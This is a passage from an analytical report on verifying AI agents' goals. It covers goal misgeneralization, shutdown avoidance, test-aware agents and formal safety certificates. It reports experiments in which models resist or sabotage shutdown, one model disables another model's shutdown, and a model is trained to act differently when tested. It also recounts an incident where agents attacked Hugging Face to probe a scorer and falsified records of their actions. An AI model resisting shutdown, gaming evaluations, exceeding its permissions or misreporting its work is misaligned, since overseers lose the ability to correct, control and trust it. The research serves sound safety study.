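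Correct feedback does not determine which goal an agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent could learn to predict the correct label or to predict the label the human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal on the training data.

Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that pursues an undesired goal but would act exactly like the intended system throughout training, because it knows that its overseers may shut it down if it behaves badly. They point out that many of their real examples were built to show goal misgeneralization, so these are weak evidence of how common it is.

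To study how much variety training needs, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal require different behaviour. In two of their three maze games, agents pursued the substitute until this share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

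They also prove that having the door open in a small share of training runs can be insufficient to rule out a policy with a different goal. Suppose the door is open in 1% of runs, the intended goal is to reach Server 1, and the total reward per run is between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to Store when the door is open, and otherwise acts optimally, loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this one.

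To fix this, they train on the levels where the agent has the highest regret, which is the gap between its reward and the best reward possible on that level. A policy that ignores Server 1 has high regret whenever the door is open, so training would concentrate on levels with open doors. They prove that this method prevents goal misgeneralization if the choice of levels and the training work well enough. In their experiments, it usually did better than ordinary training but did not always succeed, partly because regret is hard to estimate. The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels.

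*CoinRun* (2023) reports a different remedy. An agent kept learning in the levels where the coins had been moved, without reward information there, and generalised correctly to the coin.

### The training-compatible goal set

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply this ambiguity to shutdown. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training. In CoinRun, the set includes both rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

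They then consider a new state in which one action shuts the agent down and the others keep it running. Some of the states it can reach by staying on are recurrent, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect a recurrent state's reward repeatedly.

For example, suppose the agent can enter any of three rooms and stay there, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying in a room forever is worth ten times its reward. Shutdown has a reward of 0.9, and the rooms have rewards of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. The best room is then worth 0.5, so the agent chooses shutdown. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and any one of the rooms, that room is worth 9 and the agent stays on. Each goal that leads to shutdown therefore gives three goals that avoid it. No goal is counted twice, because the room with the highest reward is always the one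 that was swapped.

In general, if there are $n$ recurrent places that the agent could visit often enough, at least $n$ goals avoid shutdown for every one that accepts it. With no ties, the fraction that avoid shutdown is at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This holds within each family of goals that we get by shuffling the same numbers among the places. With nine rooms it is at least 90%. The general theorems on power-seeking use the same kind of count, but this one applies only to goals that fit the training behaviour. It needs several assumptions:

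| Assumption | Why the result needs it |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal and acts optimally for it in the new state | A policy made of habits need not follow any reward function |
| Training picks a goal at random from the compatible set | This turns a count of goals into a probability |
| There are finitely many states and actions | The proof counts the ways to shuffle the rewards |
| No reward is negative | If shutdown gives −1 and a room −2 per step, the agent prefers shutdown before and after a swap |
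| The discount factor is high | With a factor of 0.5, a room two steps away is worth no more than a single visit to the shutdown state |
| The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training | Training would otherwise limit the rewards of some of its options |
| Training never included the new state or the shutdown state | Their rewards must be free to change |

The door example shows how much the second-to-last assumption matters. Suppose Off is shutdown and the agent discounts the future only a little. With no information from training, Off is the best of the four places in a quarter of the rankings, so three quarters of goals lead the agent to avoid it, which matches $n/(n+1)$ with three alternatives. But suppose the agent chose Off over Store in training, when the door was locked. Off is then the best place in half of the rankings consistent with that choice, so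 only half of the remaining goals lead the agent to avoid it when the door opens. The agent can still choose Store, but its choice in training showed that it ranks Store below Off.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that shuffling the rewards of unvisited places never makes a goal incompatible with training. This can fail if the agent could have gone to those places. An agent that keeps walking past an unlocked room to get a reward elsewhere shows that it values the room less, even though it never goes in. A goal that gives the room a much higher reward would no longer fit what the agent did.

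The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to defend. Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of misgeneralization in agents that started from different random parameters, which suggests that training is more likely to produce some of the compatible goals than others. Brown and Young (2026) studied this bias directly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some agents were trained in two stages, with a different object in each. They then had every agent choose between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

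The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 90% of the others. They also depended on training in regular ways. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents still valued features of their first object after training on a second. A model with 57 parameters, shared by 298 agents, predicted preferences from a description of the training alone. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

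This is good evidence against a uniform draw, at least for these agents, but it doesn't show that trained agents accept shutdown, because training could favour goals that lead them to avoid it. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one type of task and one training run for each sequence of objects, so the specific patterns they found may not hold in other settings. In a similar maze, Langosco and colleagues found a preference for colour over shape. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

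### Agents that can recognise a test

In the cases so far, the agent behaved differently in new situations because training did not determine what it would do there. An agent might also behave well only when it notices signs of testing. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that finite tests cannot identify whether such an agent is aligned, meaning that it follows the norms its evaluators intend.

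The theorem assumes that evaluators see behaviour in only finitely many interactions, that some possible agents respond to signs of testing, and that two hypotheses about the agent predict the same behaviour in the tested interactions but different behaviour elsewhere. The two hypotheses then give the same probability to every possible test result, so no test of this kind can distinguish them.

The proof is correct, but its third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof also doesn't require the agent to recognise tests. Policies 1 and 2 satisfy the third assumption when the door is locked in every test, and neither can recognise a test. The number of tests doesn't have to be finite either, since the same argument applies to a verification proof that covers an infinite region but leaves some cases out.

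If an agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, a random sample of realistic situations gives a fair estimate of how often it misbehaves. If it recognises tests and behaves well only during them, the estimate will be too low, and a larger sample will not correct it.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how different the agent's behaviour can be in tests and in use:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)}$$

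Here $V$ is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the agent's observations $Z$ reveal about which setting $R$ it is in. If the observations reveal nothing, $V$ is zero. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, but the limit applies to average behaviour. If a trigger appears once in a million uses, the observations reveal almost nothing on average, and the agent can still do anything when the trigger appears.

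In a simulation that illustrates the problem, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in tests but are there only half the time in use. One policy always takes the safe route, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

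Santos-Grueiro then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when its instructions said it was in a test and "comply" when they said it was in use. The model chose the right label every time on new prompts with the same two sets of instructions. With reworded instructions, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%), and most of its answers contained neither label. The model had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to whether it was being tested.

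As Santos-Grueiro says, this example shows only that such a model can exist. The researcher trained it to switch, and the labels stand in for real behaviour. The rewording results are still worrying for testers, because the model answered "comply" only once in the 2,880 cases. A tester who tried all these rewordings but not the original would have found almost no sign of the model's second mode.

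### Is certification impossible?

Agarwal (2026) makes a broader claim in *No Certificate for Alignment*, that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable when alignment concerns behaviour on every input. A sound procedure certifies only aligned systems, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some power of the system's size. Agarwal gives two separate reasons for the claim.

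The first reason is computational. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no procedure can be fast, sound and complete for all of them unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm (P = NP), which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can run any program, no procedure can always decide such questions, however long it runs. Agarwal acknowledges that this stronger result doesn't apply to deployed language models, which have limited context and numerical precision.

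This part is sound for specifications of the usual kind, but it concerns the worst case. A particular network may be easy to verify, as the ACAS Xu networks now are. Developers also don't need a complete verifier. If a verifier rejects some good systems but accepts a good one that the developer can build, that system still has a valid certificate.

The second reason is statistical, since a fast verifier can query a system on only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal argues that, for any such set of queries, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same answers, so the verifier must reach the same verdict on both. It is unsound if it accepts both and incomplete if it rejects both.

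In the example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers. If no query falls in that range, the aligned system and the misaligned one give identical answers.

However, the proof assumes that a verifier learns about a system only by querying it, but Agarwal's own definition gives the verifier the system itself as input, including its parameters. In the example, the verifier can read $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05. This one-step check is always correct and covers infinitely many inputs without querying any of them. Neural network verifiers also read the weights.

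If P = NP, a verifier that reads the weights could use a fast, sound and complete method to check linear specifications of ReLU networks, even over infinitely many inputs. Agarwal's claim that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP is therefore wrong for such a verifier.

The conclusion that no procedure has all three properties still holds, because the computational argument is enough to prove it for expressive networks. The claim of a second, independent barrier fails, although that barrier does apply to an outside auditor who can prompt a model but cannot see its weights.

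Agarwal's experiment supports this reading. It involved a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons that was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A simple interval-based method, which reads the weights, proved this for up to 49% of the square but not all of it. Agarwal takes the failure as evidence of the statistical barrier, but the method failed because its bounds were loose or because the property was false, not because it made too few queries. The 32 neurons can divide the plane into at most 529 pieces on which the network is linear, so a complete verifier could check every piece and either prove the property or find a counterexample.

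### What a larger region achieves

Adding the open door to the verified region reduces the number of goals that fit each policy. With the door locked, 12 of the 24 rankings fit each policy. When the region includes both door positions, 6 rankings fit Policy 1, all with Store at the top, and 3 fit Policy 2, all with Server 1 at the top and Store above Off. Policy 2's three rankings differ only in where they place Server 2, which would matter if someone closed Server 1. Even a region that covers every input can leave the goal ambiguous, but two policies that agree on every input cannot behave differently in the same environment.

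Training on levels with moved coins changed what the CoinRun agents learned. Verifying the agents on such levels would have found the failure but left the agents unchanged. A proof over a region that included these levels would also cover rare cases that a 2% sample might miss.

For agents that may recognise tests, the region should include inputs with and without the signs of a test, and the specification should require the same behaviour in both cases. Santos-Grueiro's model would fail this check if the region included both of the original sets of instructions. The check works only for the signs that someone thought to include in the region.

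Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and a goal may depend on any of them. An automatic search for situations where two goals lead to different behavior helps only if it can produce such situations. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, when none of the original levels distinguished the two goals, the method that edited levels could prevent goal misgeneralization only if its edits could create levels that did.

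## Do current language-model agents have stable goals?

The agents discussed so far have had some goal, known or unknown. Whether agents built on language models have one is an empirical question. A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes its next action, such as a command or a trade. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The instructions are usually a system prompt from whoever deploys the agent and messages from a user.

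### Effort towards a given goal

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores each model's goal-directedness using an estimate of what the model can do. To get this estimate, the researchers tested each skill a task requires on its own, then simulated an agent that uses each skill as well in the full task as the model did in the separate tests.

One study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of up to five. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had random errors of about 10%. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then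 measured each one only once. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that effort is partly a property of the model. The prompt mattered less. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it remained far below its estimated ability.

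A low score doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks goals. The researchers point out that training may also have rewarded models for short outputs and quick answers, and an agent that wants both a tall tower and a short transcript would stop measuring early. The test excludes reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, because these models often made up the environment's replies.

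### Goal drift

An agent may start out pursuing its assigned goal and then abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals called for different investments. Emails and news articles then argued for the other goal, without ordering the agent to switch. The drift score is the drop in the fraction of the budget invested in companies that suit the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure.

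With a prompt that simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. The emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or to avoiding harm, which developers train models to value. Telling the agent in a few added sentences that this was its only goal reduced drift in every model.

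In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily, as a means to its real one, and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of those steps with one word-piece repeated to the same length, and most drift scores fell sharply. When they instead filled the record with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that the agents were continuing a pattern in their own record, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

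Newer models resist the same pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, although neither had drifted in its own runs. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

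Unclear instructions explained some of the apparent drift. An earlier prompt did not explicitly say that the budget included money tied up in existing shares, and GPT-5-mini did not follow its goal perfectly. It did so consistently once the prompt included this detail.

Menon and colleagues also gave agents a system prompt with one goal and a user message with the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning usually followed the user. Whether the latter two models drifted from their goal depends on whether the system prompt or the user should take priority.

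The environment mattered too. In a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told agents to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than trading with many tools. They used ten runs per condition for trading and five for the emergency room, and agents in both environments chose between only two goals.

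*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives some evidence that agents have values of their own, although the results above could mean that they simply follow whatever is in their record. Across three models and three pairs of values, coding agents broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than rules that protected them. So some effect of training persists across prompts, at least for values that developers train for. The paper did not test values unrelated to safety, such as code readability.

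### Preferences and the wording of questions

Another way to look for goals is to ask a model to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this with 23 models. It used forced choices between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a utility function could explain the answers. In the Thurstonian model, which is a standard way to fit such data, each outcome $i$ has an average utility $u_i$ and some random variation $\sigma_i$. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

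$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference in utility equals the denominator, the model chooses $i$ 84% of the time.

*Utility Engineering* found that larger models' choices fit a ranking more closely. The probability that a model's choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, fell below 1% for the largest models. The paper concludes that large models develop value systems that guide their actions.

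The choices could be consistent only because the questions all have the same form. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests this by asking for the same information in two ways. Suppose a model says that a lamp is worth \$40 and a chair \$60. If the lamp is on sale for \$30 and the chair for \$35, a buyer gains \$10 from the lamp and \$25 from the chair, so the chair's price would have to rise by \$15 for the offers to be equally good. The paper asks models for that price change directly and checks whether one set of valuations fits both kinds of answer. It concludes that the judgments are not self-consistent.

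Changing the wording of a question can also change the preference a model expresses. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had models choose between items such as numbers, names and cities, using 50 different prompts. The prompt activated or suppressed each preference, and decisive or judgmental wording brought out stronger preferences than aesthetic or psychological wording. Preferences about human lives or policies may not be as sensitive to wording as these trivial ones, but the result means that a utility function fitted to one prompt may not hold for another.

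Even a consistent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first reproduced the consistent choices with seven models. The outcomes the models ranked were policies and numbers of lives saved among various religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

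They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Half of the prompts named an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other half named one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the promises. If preferences acted as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have been better.

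| Comparison | How often the panel chose the first kind of entry |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome vs dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Prompt urging a strong effort vs ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the preferred outcomes was 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect is small. The models could write better, since urging them to try harder improved the results. Part of that improvement may be due to length, because the models also wrote longer texts when urged, and the panel tended to prefer longer texts.

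This is good evidence that the ranking does not work as a general motive. However, a person who prefers one charity to another might write equally good essays for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and refusals. The result for harmful outcomes also suggests that models sometimes respond to consequences, although Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because training had probably taught models to oppose them.

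### Interfering with shutdown

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down before achieving it. Evidence that models resist shutdown might therefore show that they have goals that persist even when they conflict with instructions.

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had 13 models solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With a clearer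 instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes that the models resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and could not tell which mattered more. Its interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

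| Condition | Share of runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt says a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Prompt says shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance warning, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

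Compliance meant using the command that triggers shutdown as the next action. This test is much stricter than Palisade's, because a model that first tried to save its work also failed. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged its shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

Gemini's written reasoning fitted this explanation. When it received a warning but did not comply, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these cases, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

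Google DeepMind doesn't claim that the new instructions would always work. Even if the model never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate for that prompt could be up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well, including when the Google DeepMind team tried them in its environment.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the clarified instructions may only outweigh the model's reason to avoid shutdown. The model might still recognise that staying on helps it achieve its goals, and developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful action that would help it do so. One reply was that shutdown in this environment obstructs one specific task, so the result gives no additional evidence of a general drive for self-preservation. Palisade also attributes the resistance to shutdown largely to a drive to complete the task. The disagreement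 is about whether the same reasoning would lead models to resist shutdown, or seek power, in many other situations.

A second set of experiments is harder to explain by an assigned task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model in 99.7% of trials. The two models had a history of positive interactions. According to one of the researchers, the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. Fortune also describes a Google DeepMind study that had found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress this. But Gemini 3 Flash was given the positive history as text, so this behaviour may depend on context too.

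Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future systems probably will too unless someone intervenes. But Thorstad thinks this evidence gives little support to the stronger claim that they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, for four reasons. The maths task involved no significant harm. The evidence came from a single study of a single task. Most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually unsafe. And Google DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the models it tested.

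The lack of harm is the strongest of these reasons, because models might treat a maths exercise very differently from a catastrophe. The argument about Grok 4 is weaker, because it is based only on resistance after models had been told to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model with the most persistent resistance, so its results don't show that the clearer instructions would have worked on that model. Thorstad also writes that telling models the reason for the shutdown eliminated resistance. But Google DeepMind added this reason to instructions that had already achieved full compliance, so the experiment can't show the effect of the reason alone.

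### Inferring motives from records

The researchers in these experiments could change the prompt and see what happened. It is harder to infer a motive after an incident. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to establish why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared with each other.

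The attack alone fits several goals, such as stealing the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be finding out how the test's automated scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, but they falsely believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. An observer who knew only what the agents did and how the scorer really worked would probably have inferred the wrong goal.

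It is also unclear how to describe the agents' goal. "Pass my own test" explains much of the behaviour, but some agents risked failing their own test by running experiments to get information for the others. Many of them had little to lose, because they had nearly run out of time or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The agents also wrote that they wanted to help their peers, and they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

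METR's evidence has several gaps. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, apparently as small tests. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and these often uncritically adopted the studied agent's point of view. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, so it couldn't test how the model's behaviour changed with the circumstances. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigation therefore provides evidence about what the agents were trying to do that week, but little about their dispositions.

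### One network, many apparent goals

A trained network's parameters determine how it responds to every possible prompt, but they don't give it a single goal if it pursues different goals under different prompts, as models did in many of these experiments. For example, the same Qwen3-235B model kept pursuing profit when it started a run itself, but stopped when it continued from another model's record.

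The door example can include this kind of dependence. Suppose the agent's input includes an instruction, either "go to Store" or "go to Server 1", and the network goes to the named place if it can and to Store otherwise. It behaves like Policy 1 with the first instruction and like Policy 2 with the second. A verifier could prove that the network never enters the Corridor for any input in a region that contains only the first instruction. If someone changed the instruction, the proof would still be true, but it would not cover the new input.

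The same rule connects instructions to destinations in both cases. An input-output specification can express this rule, because each input names the goal and the goal determines the permitted moves. If two networks obey the rule at every input, so does any mixture of them. So "pursues the goal it has been given" is easier to specify than "pursues a single goal, whatever it is".

For real agents, the specification must define which text counts as an instruction and which instruction takes priority when two conflict. In Menon and colleagues' test, models resolved such a conflict in different ways. The input region must also include other text the agent might read, such as emails, another agent's record or messages from its peers, because these also changed behaviour. Google DeepMind's 1,000 runs for each prompt tested only a tiny part of such a region.

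Some tendencies did persist when the prompt or task changed, such as coding agents' greater reluctance to break rules that protect privacy or security. These tendencies are more likely to be properties of the network itself. But they are differences in how often something happens across many inputs, so an input-output specification cannot express them exactly, just as it could not exactly express the 10% limit on ending in Server 1.

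As with the swapped server rooms, a specification of the network alone doesn't include the effects of its outputs. If someone disconnected the shutdown script in Google DeepMind's environment but left the prompt and messages unchanged, the network would produce the same output and continue running.

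## What does a model of the environment add?

The consequences of a network's outputs depend on its environment, so the standard approach is to join the policy to a model of the environment and verify the resulting closed loop.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli write input-output rules for robots without a model of the environment. In one example, if there is an obstacle within 7 centimetres on the right and the other directions are clear, the network must prefer turning left to turning right. The 7-centimetre threshold already contains a fact about the environment, because it is the shortest distance at which the robot can still turn away at full speed. Networks often break such rules somewhere, so they also measure the violation rate, the share of the input region where the rule fails. They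 describe this rate as an overestimate of the probability of failure in use, but whether it is one depends on where the robot goes. If a policy breaks a rule on 1% of the region and its own moves keep taking it into that 1%, it will fail much more than 1% of the time.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write a closed loop with a neural network controller $u$ as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon_t\big)\,\delta$$

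Here $x_t$ is the state, $F$ describes how the state changes by itself, $B$ describes how the network's outputs act on it, and $\delta$ is the length of a time step. The disturbance $\epsilon_t$ can take any value in a given set. The system must get from every starting state to a goal set within $T$ steps, whatever the disturbances (the reach property), and it must never enter an unsafe state during those steps (the avoid property).

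### Always and eventually

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for claims about what happens over time. The formula $\Box p$ ("always $p$") means that $p$ holds now and at every later step, and $\Diamond p$ ("eventually $p$") means that $p$ holds now or at some later step. The order of the two operators matters when they are combined. $\Box\Diamond p$ means that $p$ keeps recurring forever, while $\Diamond\Box p$ means that $p$ always holds from some step on.

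"Never reaches a server" is $\Box\neg(\text{Server 1} \lor \text{Server 2})$, where $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". With the door open, each policy in the door example has a single run from the Hub, which stays in one place forever after at most two moves. We can therefore check any such claim by following the run:

| Claim | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always outside both servers | True | False (second move) |
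| Eventually in Store | True | False |
| Eventually always in Server 1 | False | True |

If the model also includes the run with the door locked, Policy 2 still fails the first requirement, since one bad run is enough.

These are linear-time claims, which are trace properties, so a system satisfies one if all its runs do. Branching-time logics treat the future as a tree of possible continuations, so they can also express that some continuation has a given property. Suppose an agent works until its operator presses a stop button, which may happen at any step or never. A second agent is identical except that its button is disconnected. "It is always possible for the agent to stop" is true of the first agent and false of the second.

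The claim that an agent can always be stopped means that at every point on every run, some continuation leads to a stop. Branching-time logic can express this, but no linear-time claim is equivalent to it. For example, one agent might stop when its operator presses a button, while a second works forever. The second agent's only run is also a possible run of the first, because the operator might never press the button. So the second agent satisfies every linear-time claim that the first does, even though it can never be stopped. The branching-time claim doesn't specify who can bring about the stop. Specifying that requires a logic of strategic ability.

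### Inductive invariants

Following every run is impractical when there are many states, and unrolling the system for a fixed number of steps cannot usually prove an "always" claim. An inductive invariant avoids both problems. Suppose a set of states $I$ contains every starting state and no forbidden state, and no step of the closed loop leaves it. Then the system never reaches a forbidden state, however long it runs. The condition about steps is an input-output specification. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, it requires

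$$\forall s \in I:\ \pi(s) \in \{a : T(s,a) \in I\}$$

For "the agent never enters the Corridor", we can take $I$ to be the Hub (with the door locked or open), Off and Store:

| State in $I$ | Moves that stay in $I$ |
|---|---|
| Hub, door locked | Off, Store (all available moves) |
| Hub, door open | Off, Store |
| Off or Store | The agent stays there anyway |

Only the second row restricts the policy, so the claim about runs of any length reduces to one constraint on one input. When the door is open, the agent must choose Off or Store. Policy 1 satisfies this constraint and Policy 2 doesn't.

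Proving a true claim may require a smaller invariant than the obvious one. For example, a policy that goes from the Hub to Store but would choose Server 1 if it were in the Corridor never ends in Server 1. However, "everywhere except Server 1" is not an invariant for this policy, because the step from the Corridor leaves that set. The smaller set above, without the Corridor, is an invariant. For a policy that goes through the Corridor to Server 2, the larger set is an invariant and the smaller one is not.

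No single input-output specification accepts exactly the policies that never end in Server 1, because mixtures of acceptable policies can be unacceptable. But each acceptable policy has its own invariant, since the set of states it can reach always qualifies as one. A verifier that can choose a different invariant for each policy therefore need not reject any acceptable policies. In practice, finding an invariant simple enough to describe and check is hard.

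### Barrier certificates

When states are continuous, we can describe the invariant with a function. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step can raise $B$ from 0 or below to above 0.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a line and starts somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A restricted area begins at 1. Its controller is a single ReLU neuron, $u(x) = -\max(x, 0)$, and each step takes it to

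$$x' = x + 0.5\,u(x) + w$$

where the disturbance $w$ is between −0.2 and 0.2. The function $B(x) = x - 0.5$ is a barrier certificate. If $x$ is between 0 and 0.5, the next position is at most $0.5x + 0.2$, which is at most 0.45. If $x$ is negative, the next position is below 0.2. The robot therefore never gets past 0.5.

By the same calculation, any other controller for this robot must satisfy $u(x) \le 0.6 - 2x$ for every $x \le 0.5$ to keep $x'$ at or below 0.5 despite the largest disturbance. This is an ordinary input-output specification, which a verifier can check on the network alone, but we needed the environment model to derive it.

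A similar method works for probabilities. Suppose, as before, that the agent must end in Server 1 at most 10% of the time. Let $p$ be the probability that it enters the Corridor and $q$ the probability that it then chooses Server 1. We give each state a number: 1 for Server 1, 0.1 for the Hub, some $c$ for the Corridor, and 0 for the other places. If the average number after a step is never higher than the number before it, the agent's chance of ever reaching Server 1 from the Hub is at most the Hub's number, 0.1. This requires $pc \le 0.1$ and $q \le c$, and each condition restricts what the agent does on only one input. A policy that always enters the Corridor but chooses Server 1 just 5% of the time passes with $c = 0.1$. Probability theorists call such an assignment of numbers a supermartingale.

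Researchers increasingly train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, that this is attractive because a certificate may be very hard to find but is much easier to check. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the certificate, and a small trusted program can check it.

### Reachability analysis

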